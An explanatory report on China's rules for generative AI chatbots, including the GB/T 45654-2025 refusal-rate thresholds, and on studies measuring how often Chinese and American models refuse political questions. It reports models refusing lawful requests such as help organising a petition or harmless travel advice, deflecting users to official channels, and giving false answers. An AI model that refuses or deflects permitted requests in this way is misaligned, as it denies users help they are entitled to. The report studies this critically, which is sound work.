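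The regulator's strongest power is probably control over who may launch a service. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launching. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS, an institute that studies Asia. After registration, the regulator still audits how models answer politically sensitive questions, and in a campaign from April to July 2025 it had companies improve their blocking of political and pornographic content.

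### At least 95 per cent, at most 5 per cent

A national standard turns these phrases into numbers. The current version, GB/T 45654-2025 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but its stated uses include registration, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft it.

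The standard tells a service to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that "obviously induce" illegal and unhealthy content, and to answer all others. The test works as follows:

1. The assessor builds a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. They cover 17 risks, with at least 20 questions for each.
2. The assessor builds a second bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer. These cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, again with at least 20 questions for each.
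3. The assessor draws at least 300 questions at random from each bank.
4. The model passes if it refuses at least 95 per cent of the first group and at most 5 per cent of the second.

With 300 questions from each bank, a model can answer 15 forbidden questions and refuse 15 permitted ones and still pass, while Article 6.21 includes no similar allowance for errors.

The 17 risks are no clearer than the measures. Eight, including harm to the national image and "false and harmful information", repeat or extend Article 4, and the other nine concern discrimination. Each group ends with a catch-all, such as "other types of discriminatory content". The standard adds detailed rules for counting violations but little guidance on what qualifies as one.

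Companies have to define the prohibited content themselves, partly with keyword lists. The standard recommends at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of the eight political risks. Keywords are clear but usually too broad. Services must also screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter "illegal or unhealthy" information, which gives users who don't know what that covers a reason to avoid questions that might count.

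### How much more do Chinese models refuse?

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics in 2023 and 2025. They put each question to nearly every model in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time.

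Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist working on nuclear weapons. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu suggest this may be because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. If so, the model withheld harmless advice because it was close to a sensitive subject.

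*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment with newer models. It used 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows the share of English requests the models refused.

| Developer's country | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
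|---|---|---|---|
| China (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States (two GPT models, Claude, Gemini) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities, recommending official channels instead.

The researchers also varied whether a request expressed an opinion or asked for help mobilising people. Chinese models refused 33 per cent of requests that expressed an opinion and 60 per cent of those that asked for help mobilising people. They refused 54 per cent of mobilising requests even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated harsh criticism but removed posts that could mobilise people.

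The models are stricter than those censors in one respect, refusing 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. That average includes criticism of foreign and invented governments, so the figure for China alone is probably higher. Three of the four Chinese models often refused such requests even though they correctly labelled the criticism as non-mobilising about 95 per cent of the time when asked to classify it.

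### Law or training data?

Chinese law might cause these refusals by leading companies to train and filter their models cautiously. Decades of censorship might also have caused them indirectly, by removing sensitive subjects from the text the models learn from. Clearer legal wording could make companies less cautious, but it couldn't restore the missing text.

Pan and Xu tried to separate the two in three ways. First, they compared each model's answers in Chinese and English, since missing Chinese text should affect Chinese answers more. Refusals were higher in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. This comparison can't fully separate the two, because a Chinese company may train its model on more censored text, and the model may apply what it learns from that text in both languages.

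Pan and Xu also tested 30 less sensitive questions and found a much smaller gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models, so Chinese models aren't simply reluctant or incapable in general. But Pan and Xu had confirmed that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, had information on these subjects. A model trained on censored text would have read about them too, so we would expect the smaller gap whether or not censored training data caused the larger one.

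ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models, and it was the only one tested in a version released before the measures took effect. This suggests that the measures increased refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain the difference, and one model is not enough evidence to tell. Pan and Xu state that their study doesn't establish causation.

In the petition experiment, Kimi explained how to organise a petition in Canada but refused to do so for China, so the refusal can't be due to a lack of training data on how to organise petitions. The training data could still have led Kimi to avoid the subject of petitions in China.

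Chinese law can't explain the whole effect of a Chinese setting either. The American models refused 23 per cent of requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy, although Chinese regulators don't license them. If whatever causes this difference affects Chinese models equally, it explains about 23 of the 62 percentage points between the Chinese models' refusal rates for the two settings. The remaining 39 could come from the law, the training data or both. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that language has a related effect, with GPT-4o and Claude Opus giving answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

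Liu and colleagues list companies' uncertainty about the rules, training data and general safety training as possible causes of the models refusing so broadly. They point out that a Chinese developer risks more by answering a forbidden question than by refusing a permitted one. Bookshops face the same imbalance. The experiment can't show that this imbalance caused the refusals, and nobody has compared Chinese models under a vague rule and a clear one.

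### Can a cap on needless refusals work?

The 5 per cent cap addresses a weakness of most content rules, which penalise forbidden answers but not needless refusals. To pass, a model has to distinguish the questions it should refuse from those it should answer, because refusing more questions overall would break the cap and refusing fewer would miss the 95 per cent minimum.

Suppose a model scores every question by how forbidden it looks, and the scores for forbidden and permitted questions follow bell curves of the same width. The two averages must then be at least 3.3 standard deviations apart for the model to meet both thresholds. On the ordinary safety questions in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, Qwen 2.5 7B would have met both easily, but Llama 3 8B refused too many harmless prompts and DeepSeek-R1 7B answered too many harmful ones.

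However, the cap applies only to questions in the permitted bank. An assessor who isn't sure whether a question harms the national image can leave it out of both banks. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 political questions, of which 50 are plainly forbidden, 800 are plainly permitted and 150 are doubtful. If it refuses all the doubtful questions and 2 per cent of the permitted ones, its official rate of needless refusals would be 2 per cent, although it refuses 166 of the 950 questions that aren't plainly forbidden, or 17 per cent.

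Vague wording may explain why models decline to help with a lawful petition even though the standard says that all questions except obviously extreme or obviously illegal ones "shall be answered". The requests in Liu and colleagues' experiment were neither, so on a natural reading the standard required answers. But a company could reply that a petition threatens "social stability", and nothing in the standard would prove it wrong.

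The cap on refusals is even weaker for specialised models. Under a clear but very broad rule, the developer of a medical chatbot may leave irrelevant subjects such as history out of the permitted bank, but those subjects then go into the bank of questions the model should refuse.

The cap also depends on what counts as a refusal, which the standard doesn't define. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the extra refusals for requests set in China fell from 62 to about 20 percentage points. But 23 per cent of the answers to political requests were deflections, such as sending the user to official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English. If assessors count deflections as answers, a company can stay under the cap without giving users what they asked for.

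Competition may limit refusals more than the cap does, at least on subjects that customers care about. The standard's American translators doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. But few customers are likely to switch chatbots because one refuses a request about a petition.

The bank of permitted questions could still become useful if the regulator added borderline questions and published them. Companies would then have examples of what their chatbots may answer. In the Bluesky experiment, labelled examples helped AI moderators almost as much as a detailed policy did. The standard doesn't call for the banks to be published, and publishing borderline questions would require the regulator to state which criticisms of the government a chatbot may write.
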